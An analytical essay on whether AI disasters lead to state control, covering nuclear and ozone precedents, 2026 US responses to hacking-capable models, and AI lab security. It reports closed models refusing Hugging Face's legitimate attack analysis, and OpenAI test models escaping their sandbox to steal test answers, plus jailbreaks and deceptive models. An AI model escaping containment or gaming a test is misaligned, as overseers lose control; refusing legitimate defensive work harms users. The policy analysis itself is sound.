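A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19 suggests that disasters are more likely to lead to agreements between countries when a trusted institution exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a solution is ready to use. These four cases are well documented, often come up in debates about AI, and led to different amounts of cooperation.

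Chernobyl met all five. A reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, and fallout spread as far as Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. It didn't disclose the full extent of the disaster until August. Countries could see that they needed a rule requiring a government to warn its neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear experts and treaty drafters, and the Soviet Union was a member. Within five months of the explosion, countries had agreed two treaties, one on notifying others of an accident and one on helping afterwards.

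The treaties came quickly partly because they required so little, and neither limited the reactors a country could build. A severe accident also does not guarantee a treaty. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale, but led only to a non-binding action plan.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, led to no treaty. A cooling failure and operator mistakes melted part of the reactor's core. The plant released very little radiation and nobody died immediately, but about 140,000 people left the area, alarmed by contradictory official statements. Foreign governments studied the accident, and some changed their training and emergency plans. But no harm had crossed a border, and the United States could fix the failings exposed by the accident without anyone else's agreement.

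After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. After Chernobyl, that institute became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. US companies also cancelled many planned reactors, partly because costs were already rising before the accident, and the regulator didn't approve a new one until 2012.

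Four well-known cases can't establish what makes agreements happen, especially when the conditions overlap and whoever compares the cases already knows how they ended. But the two nuclear accidents suggest that domestic controls are easier to get than international rules. A government doesn't need a trusted international body or harm in several countries to take emergency powers over AI. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, so national controls might well come first after a disaster, even if an international agreement would work better.

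### Disasters that change little

Famous disasters are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that changed something. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoided this bias by studying 85 countries. It compared how often natural disasters struck each country from 2007 to 2011, and how much harm they did, with that country's own past, then looked at how far the country's policies for reducing disaster risk had improved by 2011–2015.

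Most countries improved, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters did no better than the rest, and on average slightly worse. Chile and Japan are both rich countries that had unusually destructive disasters in the period, but Chile reported one of the largest improvements and Japan almost none.

Governments scored their own progress, which makes the data less reliable. An earthquake also has no culprit to pursue or ban, and the measures studied were mostly things like early warning systems, which give a government little new power. The study is good evidence that disasters don't automatically lead to better preparation. It is much weaker evidence on whether an attack would lead to crackdowns, and Peltz's finding that democratic decline goes with man-made emergencies, but not natural ones, suggests that attacks and natural disasters have different political effects.

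A mid-sized disaster might also fail to slow the companies and countries competing to build powerful AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a company and losing is worth nothing, but whoever wins has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that lowers everyone's payoff by 50. Winning is then worth 95 on average and losing is worth minus 5, so the company is 100 better off winning than losing. If a mid-sized disaster convinces the company that a catastrophe would lower everyone's payoff by 500 instead, winning is worth only 50 on average, but losing is worth minus 50, so the company is still 100 better off winning.

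If the company thinks it is more careful than its rival, the warning shot makes it race harder. If its own chance of causing the disaster is 5 percent and its rival's is 10 percent, its gain from winning rises from 102.5 to 125.

This works only because the disaster hurts winner and loser equally. If the law made the company that caused the disaster pay for it, racing would become less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* accepts that a severe enough warning shot could lead governments to pass such a law. The model also leaves out the possibility that a government takes over the race.

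Some shocks lead governments to speed up technological development. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of the satellite Sputnik, which alarmed the United States. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Drago and Laine expect a similar response to an AI catastrophe caused by a rival country, and much of the new money could go to a government project.

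### The case against waiting for a disaster

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is callous and mistaken to hope for a warning shot. They imagine an AI system that runs equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will reduce suffering and cost. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and the next such event seems less shocking because it is familiar.

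On this view, people recognise a warning shot only if they already have some idea of what it would mean. ChatGPT's release in 2022 worked as one because almost everyone had believed that computers couldn't talk like that. Experts can also fail to recognise a warning shot. Many AI safety researchers used to say they would want to stop development if a model deceived its developers about its goals. When an experiment showed a model doing something like this, they argued about whether it counted.

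The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI much smarter than humans would kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, in the book's online supplement, adds that such an AI wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster we survive will probably come from a weaker system and lead people to draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with AI, AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, they could say that the model wasn't smart enough to detect the trick and needed to be smarter.

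The supplement also points to COVID-19. In August 2025, most research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing around the world, even though the mere possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory might have been enough to end it. The issue had also become more partisan.

The usual reply is that what a crisis produces depends on preparation, and the history of protecting the ozone layer supports this. Scientists warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could destroy ozone, and the industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time researchers discovered a hole over Antarctica in 1985, a UN agency had built a framework for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Two years later, countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, which has since eliminated 98 percent of the chemicals it covers.

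Both groups of critics accept this reply and see it as a reason to start persuading people now. But Iraq is also an example of it, and there the people who had prepared were wrong. Higgs's theory describes the same process, in which officials in a hurry turn to whatever proposals already exist. Preparation makes a policy more likely to pass without making it any better, so it matters who prepares and whether anyone has tested their ideas. Preparation also doesn't guarantee influence. The State Department prepared detailed plans for governing Iraq before the invasion, but the officials who ran the occupation largely ignored them.

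*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues that politicians don't need to see deaths from AI before they act. They could put off dealing with most disasters because their own lives weren't at risk, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. The essay compares this to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. That comparison shows that leaders can act on a forecast, but in that case they acted by building the bomb. In September, warnings from people inside Anthropic alarmed Congress (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026), but a few days later neither Trump nor Congress was hurrying to act (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

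### Who gets the blame

The source of a disaster affects which new powers a government asks for. If someone misuses an open-weight model, the obvious targets are the release of models, the sites that host them and the people who download them. Controlling all three would require both publishing restrictions and surveillance. This is the most direct way open models could lead to lasting government control.

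When a closed model causes harm from inside the company that built it, people blame the company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated system, but they used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, to steal the answers to the test. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Senator Josh Hawley later proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The incident also drew attention to models that companies use only internally, which outsiders rarely get to test.

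These measures constrain companies without restricting what people can download. But a laboratory failure could lead to centralization if the government took over the laboratory or wrote rules so expensive to follow that only the largest companies survived.

People can also disagree about what a failure means. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but they refused because the requests looked like hacking, so it used an open-weight Chinese model. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes two researchers who drew different conclusions. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wants the US government to support competitive American open models. Robert Trager of Oxford University thinks governments are more likely to restrict open models, and would then have to do more to defend people against cyberattacks.

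Nvidia joined in by launching an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools, which Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* considers mostly a lobbying effort. The security company ThreatDown instead emphasised the risks of open models. It counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their own publishers described as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Neither open security tools nor models without guardrails had much to do with why OpenAI's models escaped. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that self-serving hype about the incident steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

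When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it couldn't tell whether the attacker had used a closed model or an open one. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whom to blame until the company came forward five days later. If the attack had shut down hospitals, a government could have banned open models in those five days, even though the attacker had used a closed one.

If a state's own use of AI caused a disaster, such as police robots killing people at a protest, the natural remedies would limit the government, through court review, disclosure or a ban on arming the robots. But the government would hold most of the evidence, some of it classified, and could blame the robots' manufacturer and demand more control over the industry. Limits on the government could also come slowly. The NSA's phone records programme continued for two years after Snowden exposed it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers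 an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that safeguards against AI misuse, including by governments, can take years to build and would come too late if work began only once the capabilities had arrived.

### What polls and emergency plans can show

Most Americans already wanted more regulation of AI before the Hugging Face attack. In March 2026, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 percent of Republicans. Annenberg's interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so the results don't reflect any effect of that news.

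Two other polls suggest what people might accept after a disaster. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters for AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8 and a ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21. But the ban also beat no regulation, by 63 to 17. This fits the argument about preparation, because people who prefer standards might support a ban if nobody offers them standards. However, AIPI campaigns for AI safety and chose the options. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80 percent of adults would let the federal government block a risky AI system.

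People answered these questions in calm conditions, not during a blackout, and their answers don't show how much freedom or money they would give up, or for how long. Iraq also suggests that officials may lead public opinion after a shock. A disaster also might not persuade people who doubt that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In one forecasting exercise, sceptics said that AI incidents killing 100,000 people would raise their estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe only from 0.10 percent to 0.25 percent. They might still want tough rules to prevent more such incidents.

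How people hear about an event may matter as much as what they already think. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. The July attack did far less damage but got far more attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests this was partly because the AI companies themselves announced the July incidents and stressed their importance, while the details of the Mexican case came from little-known security firms.

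Emergency planning offers even less evidence, because little has been done. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists as open questions what might count as a warning shot, how the US government should respond to one, and how to shut down an AI that has escaped. A written plan would show which policies were ready, but not whether a president would use them. Most plans also assume the emergency has a clear start. The researchers interviewed for IST's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) expect people to lose control of AI gradually at first, in which case there may be no obvious day to put a plan into effect.

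## How the United States responded to AI security risks in 2026

Between April and December 2026, the US government repeatedly had to decide what to do about AI models that could break into computer systems. Its decisions are only a partial test of the first chain, in which a disaster caused with open models leads to lasting state control. Most of the incidents that prompted these decisions involved closed models, and none was a disaster on the scale the chain requires.

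### Anthropic restricts Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

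Anthropic, a private company, decided without any government order who could use one of the world's most powerful hacking tools. This is a form of centralization that doesn't require state involvement. But officials soon wanted a say, and Leicht writes that the administration at one point stopped Anthropic from widening access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, after weeks of discussions that included the government.

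In early May the Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from three other companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

### The June order on testing before release

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI and hacking on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have invited companies to give the government 90 days with a new model before its release. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days. The Washington Times (2026) names Elon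 Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the draft's reported opponents, while OpenAI reportedly supported it.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

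It also created a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of essential services work together to find and fix software flaws. The clearinghouse is closer to defence than to control, because it makes targets harder to attack no matter who has the AI.

On paper, the NSA gained the authority to classify models but not to block their release. Still, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) has the subtitle "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government dealt with Anthropic without relying on the company's cooperation.

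### The export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either version without a licence. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

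The order restricted foreigners' access and took effect immediately, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic disputes this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique led Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested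 could write the same code. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also reports that the government's AI testing centre examined the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. If Anthropic is right about Kimi, the directive took a closed model off the market because of something people could still do with a rival Chinese model.

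According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the directive was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The directive also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive went beyond what the law allowed.

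The department often sends chip companies private letters like this about particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented and notes that the government had not published the letter or its reasons for sending it.

The Commerce Department restored access in steps. On 26 June Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, which let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards,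 to tell them quickly about serious workarounds, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors would worry about a company whose main product the government could switch off. The earlier dispute makes it hard to tell how much of the directive came from security concerns and how much from a quarrel with one company.

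OpenAI avoided a similar letter. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June, the government asked it to start with vetted partners only, and it agreed.

### The July break-in

Two weeks after Anthropic's models returned, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in that turned out to have been carried out by OpenAI models under test. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*. OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without its usual filters so that it could measure the most the models could do.

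Most of the immediate response came from OpenAI, which shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved, tightened its testing systems and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. A White House official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Members of both parties proposed legislation, including a plan for auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the senior Republican and Democrat on a House cybersecurity panel, wrote to ask how companies could make their testing more secure. Trump said of the AI companies, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here."

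The government forced a model off the market in June over a disputed workaround with no known victim, but after an actual break-in in July it only monitored the situation and asked questions. There were some good reasons for the difference. The most capable model in the July incident was an internal prototype with no customers, so export controls would have had little effect, and OpenAI had already disabled it. OpenAI also had a better relationship with the administration than Anthropic did. Still, the sequence is some evidence against the view that government control grows with the harm AI causes.

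### Leaving open models out of testing

In mid-July a senior White House official hinted that the administration might act on open models because of concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). But the testing framework that officials showed companies on 4 August, which the June order had called for, covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework doesn't clearly define either of those terms. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

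That same day the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that he wanted to make American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also quotes him as saying that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

Excluding open models leaves a large gap, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it has been released, even if it turns out to be dangerous. But a voluntary scheme would never have covered the leading Chinese models, whose developers have no reason to submit them to the NSA. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer made this point in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the administration feared an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than it feared Chinese competition.

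The decision may not be final. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were still considering whether to add open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

The administration also decided not to publish the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies that were not invited could only guess at its contents. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) found that some developers of open models thought their exemption would mean fewer obstacles but might lead customers to prefer a closed model that the government had in effect approved. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

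### From light regulation to the Accord

On 21 September, after further hacks by American models, Trump dismissed warnings that AI would kill people and promised not to stifle its growth. He said the Justice Department would "rein things in if we have to", but didn't explain when or under what law. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to rely on lawsuits and opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Barack Obama objected that the country doesn't regulate airlines, medicines or food that way.

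Eight days later, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves room for federal legislation later (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

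On 3 December, the White House said the six companies in the accord had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An outside auditor could find problems that a company would rather hide, but the accord is voluntary, so it doesn't let the government punish a company that ignores the findings.

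The government was much firmer about chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is more about competition with China than misuse, but it could also limit the supply of powerful open models, because Chinese developers will have fewer to publish if they can't rent enough computing power.

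### Leicht's forecast

In early August, just after the administration refused to publish its framework, Leicht predicted that state control over AI would build up slowly. New restrictions would "start as hard overreach, get shouted down into soft overreach", and still leave some control in place. Eventually cloud companies would have to ask the government before hosting a model, developers before releasing one, and multinationals before moving weights abroad.

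On this account, much of the government's power would come from seeing models first. Officials with 30 days to examine a model would realise that they could intervene. Even if they never banned anything, they could run the tests slowly or take a few extra days to return a call, and a company that needed their goodwill would wait.

By early December, the main measures had left the following:

| Measure | Who gained authority | Voluntary? | What remained |
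|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Mythos, April | Anthropic | Yes, the company's own choice | Looser limits: since October, security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |
| Executive order, 2 June | NSA and other agencies | Yes | An unpublished testing framework for closed models |
| Export directive, 12 June | Commerce Department | No | Controls lifted after 18 days, but Anthropic promised closer cooperation |
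| Accord, 29 September | Company boards and auditors, with a planned oversight board | Yes | Deadlines in December and January |
| Chip rule, 19 November | Commerce Department | No | The licence requirement |

The export directive fits the forecast best, because the government overreached, retreated within three weeks and ended up with a closer relationship with Anthropic than before. Lifting the controls didn't settle whether the Commerce Department had the power to impose them. Any company planning a release now has to consider that it might get a similar letter, and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 suggests that a request can be enough to make a company limit a release.

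The forecast was less accurate about open models. Leicht expected officials to restrict them through procurement rules, pressure on cloud companies and general talk of risk, but the administration exempted them from testing and promoted American ones. The industry's resistance to the June order also cut the review from 90 days to 30, removing two-thirds of the time in which officials could find a reason to intervene. Leicht had played down this resistance, arguing that it won only a short delay and a shorter review. In the months after the forecast, the most prominent new safety measure was a set of promises that companies made about their own conduct.

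Four months is a short time to test a prediction about a slow process, and the chip rule does extend government control over who can build advanced AI. Industry influence also doesn't necessarily prevent centralization. A few large companies helped shape rules that their smaller competitors couldn't read, and they may help decide who gets early access to the most capable models. Although the state gained less control than Leicht expected, those companies may have gained some at everyone else's expense.

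### The missing disaster

Mythos, Fable and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were all closed. Leicht attributes this to closed models' temporary lead and expects open models to cause visible harm once they catch up. The autumn's wave of hacking may have been the start of that harm, but by early December it had not led to emergency powers over AI.

No one had used AI to kill large numbers of people or cut off a region's electricity, so the link between a misuse disaster and lasting control remains untested. The government showed restraint in July and September, but the victims were companies and the public wasn't frightened, so its restraint is weak evidence of how the same officials would behave after hundreds of deaths.

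The June directive shows how quickly the government can act against a model that runs on its developer's servers. A single letter to Anthropic forced Fable off the market three days after its release. A letter like this would not work after a disaster with an open model, because no single company would control every copy.

But officials already have proposals for restricting Chinese open models. In 2025, according to Axios, the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist, which would effectively bar Americans from using their models without a licence.

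## Why concentrated AI projects attract theft and leaks

If a government responded to a disaster by closing AI models or gathering them into one project, it would create something worth stealing, which is where the second chain begins. But companies in a competitive market lose secrets too, so a theft is evidence for this chain only if concentration made it more likely or more harmful.

### What can leave a laboratory

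A model's weights are the most complete target for a thief, but they are also large. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, estimates that a model with a trillion weights fills a few terabytes. Very few people need direct access to that file, since even most researchers can work by sending requests to the model.

Training methods are much easier to carry. Thiergart (2025) says in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a valuable one can fit in a couple of lines of code. An employee can memorise it and explain it to a new employer in a sentence or two. The new employer still has to train a model, so stolen methods mostly help people who already have chips and engineers.

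A company that sells access to a model gives customers the model's outputs, so a rival can use those outputs for distillation without breaking in.

Both outsiders and insiders can steal model weights and methods. In 2022 Lapsus$, a hacking group that was little more than some teenagers on a messaging app, got into the chip company Nvidia by tricking people and took source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, uses this case to show how little sophistication a theft can require. Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, also describes how China obtained plans for the American F-35 fighter. The attackers started with some of the project's less secure contractors and used that access to reach other companies.

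Employees already have access, and AI models increasingly do too. Thiergart thinks laboratories should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat. That idea seemed more speculative in 2025 than it did after OpenAI's models got out of their test environment in July 2026.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have a bigger budget than any single company and closer help from government security experts.

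A merged project could also be safer because it would face less competition. Security measures slow research down, and Brundage notes that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company that halved its speed to protect its models would soon fall behind, and those models would no longer be worth protecting. A project with no domestic rival could accept slower research, although it might still be racing China.

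A merged project would be a more valuable target. A foreign government might assign its best hackers to it, and might start earlier, before the defences were ready. The project could also be harder to protect if it grew. If three companies with 100 employees each became one national project with 1,000, there would be one security department instead of three, but more than three times as many people whom a spy could recruit or deceive. The F-35 was a single, strategically vital programme, and its size helped make it vulnerable.

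Forethought adds that governments could get some of the benefits without a merger by helping several companies with security or requiring them to meet a high standard. It concludes that a merged project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would also try harder, and it can't tell which effect would be larger.

One critic objected that this compares a more capable merged project with less capable separate ones. Equally capable models are equally worth stealing, whoever built them. The merged project would guard its model better, so a merger should make theft less likely at any given level of capability. A merged project might reach that level sooner, but the critic thought this should count as a separate effect.

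Forethought's researchers replied that if the United States put everything it had into one project, the merger itself would give Chinese leaders more reason to believe that AGI mattered above all else and that America meant to dominate. Those leaders would then try harder to steal the same model. The critic found this plausible but said it was about China's motivation, not its incentive, and the researchers changed the word.

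The strength of this reply depends on how much China would learn from the merger. If Chinese intelligence already treats the leading American laboratories as top targets, which Ladish considers realistic, a merger can't add much motivation. It would matter more if China were now holding back. The researchers also assume that a merger would aim to beat China. China might interpret a project set up to make AI safe differently, if it believed that was the purpose.

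### How much safer one project would have to be

Suppose three companies each have a 10 percent chance of losing their weights over some period, and these chances are independent. The probability that all three keep them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent. The probability of at least one theft is therefore:

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent

Merging the companies' projects lowers the chance of any theft at all only if the merged project's own chance is below 27.1 percent. The merged project could be two and a half times as likely to lose its weights as any one of the companies and still be safer in this sense.

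The allowance shrinks if the companies' risks aren't independent, and they probably aren't, because AI companies use much of the same software and hire one another's staff. Suppose each company still has a 10 percent chance of theft, but half of it comes from a flaw they all share. There is a 5 percent chance that someone exploits the shared flaw and robs all three. Otherwise, each company has a separate chance of theft of about 5.3 percent. The probability of at least one theft is now 1 − (0.95 × 0.947³), or about 19 percent. If the whole risk came from shared flaws, that probability would be 10 percent, and a merged project would reduce it only by being safer than each of the companies it replaced.

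One theft can also make others less likely. A thief who has robbed one company may not bother with the other two, and if there were never more than one theft, the total risk would rise to 30 percent.

The three companies' models and the merged project's model are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. If the merged project's model could do twice as much harm once stolen, its chance of theft would have to be halved to keep the expected harm the same. With independent risks, the limit falls from 27.1 to about 13.6 percent. With the half-shared risks, it falls to just under 10 percent, which removes nearly all of the merged project's advantage.

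These numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different answer. But they show that having fewer places to steal from doesn't by itself settle the question in favor of a single project.

### RAND's five security levels

Nobody can measure how likely a laboratory is to suffer a theft, so security experts usually assess what kind of attacker it could stop. Most use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

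| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as people who send out scams or ransomware in bulk |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most moderately funded state operations, including those of a major power with higher priorities |
| 5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

Even level 5 is not a guarantee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. The standard, first published in May 2026, attempts to work out what an AI data centre would need to reach that level.

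In early 2024 Ladish guessed that most laboratories were between levels 2 and 3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3. Another account of the same report, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), places them below level 3.

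On these figures, the leading companies have moved up by less than one level in almost three years, while their models have become far more dangerous if stolen. The estimates are informal and come from different people, so small differences between them mean little. The scale measures a laboratory's security relative to its attackers' abilities, and attackers now have AI to help them, so a company has to keep improving just to stay at level 3.

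Companies' own targets have also been below level 5. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended roughly level 4 once AI was doing almost all of the company's research with little human involvement, and lower levels before that.

### Whether anyone can protect the weights

Ladish argues that companies will not reach level 5 security under current incentives. The RAND work suggested that this might take five years of research, and Ladish guesses that it would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, so any company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that didn't. Ladish also expects that someone has already stolen model weights without the public finding out, because victims never detect most state hacking, which would make the lack of confirmed thefts weak reassurance.

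Brundage calls people who consider protection hopeless "security doomers" and thinks they are trying to protect too much. Methods will leak, because people talk and change jobs. Weights are easier to protect because they are very large and few people need them. Data centre operators could limit how much data leaves, check that outgoing traffic looks like ordinary model answers, and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights.

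A two-terabyte file would take 200 days to leave through a connection limited to ten gigabytes a day, which would give guards a long time to notice. Such a limit would work best for a model with few users, because a popular chatbot's legitimate answers could exceed it.

Brundage claims only that stealing the weights could cost much more than training a similar model, not that theft would be impossible. The private keys that secure online shopping are one precedent for guarding something valuable while using it constantly. They would be worth billions to a thief, and their owners routinely keep them safe.

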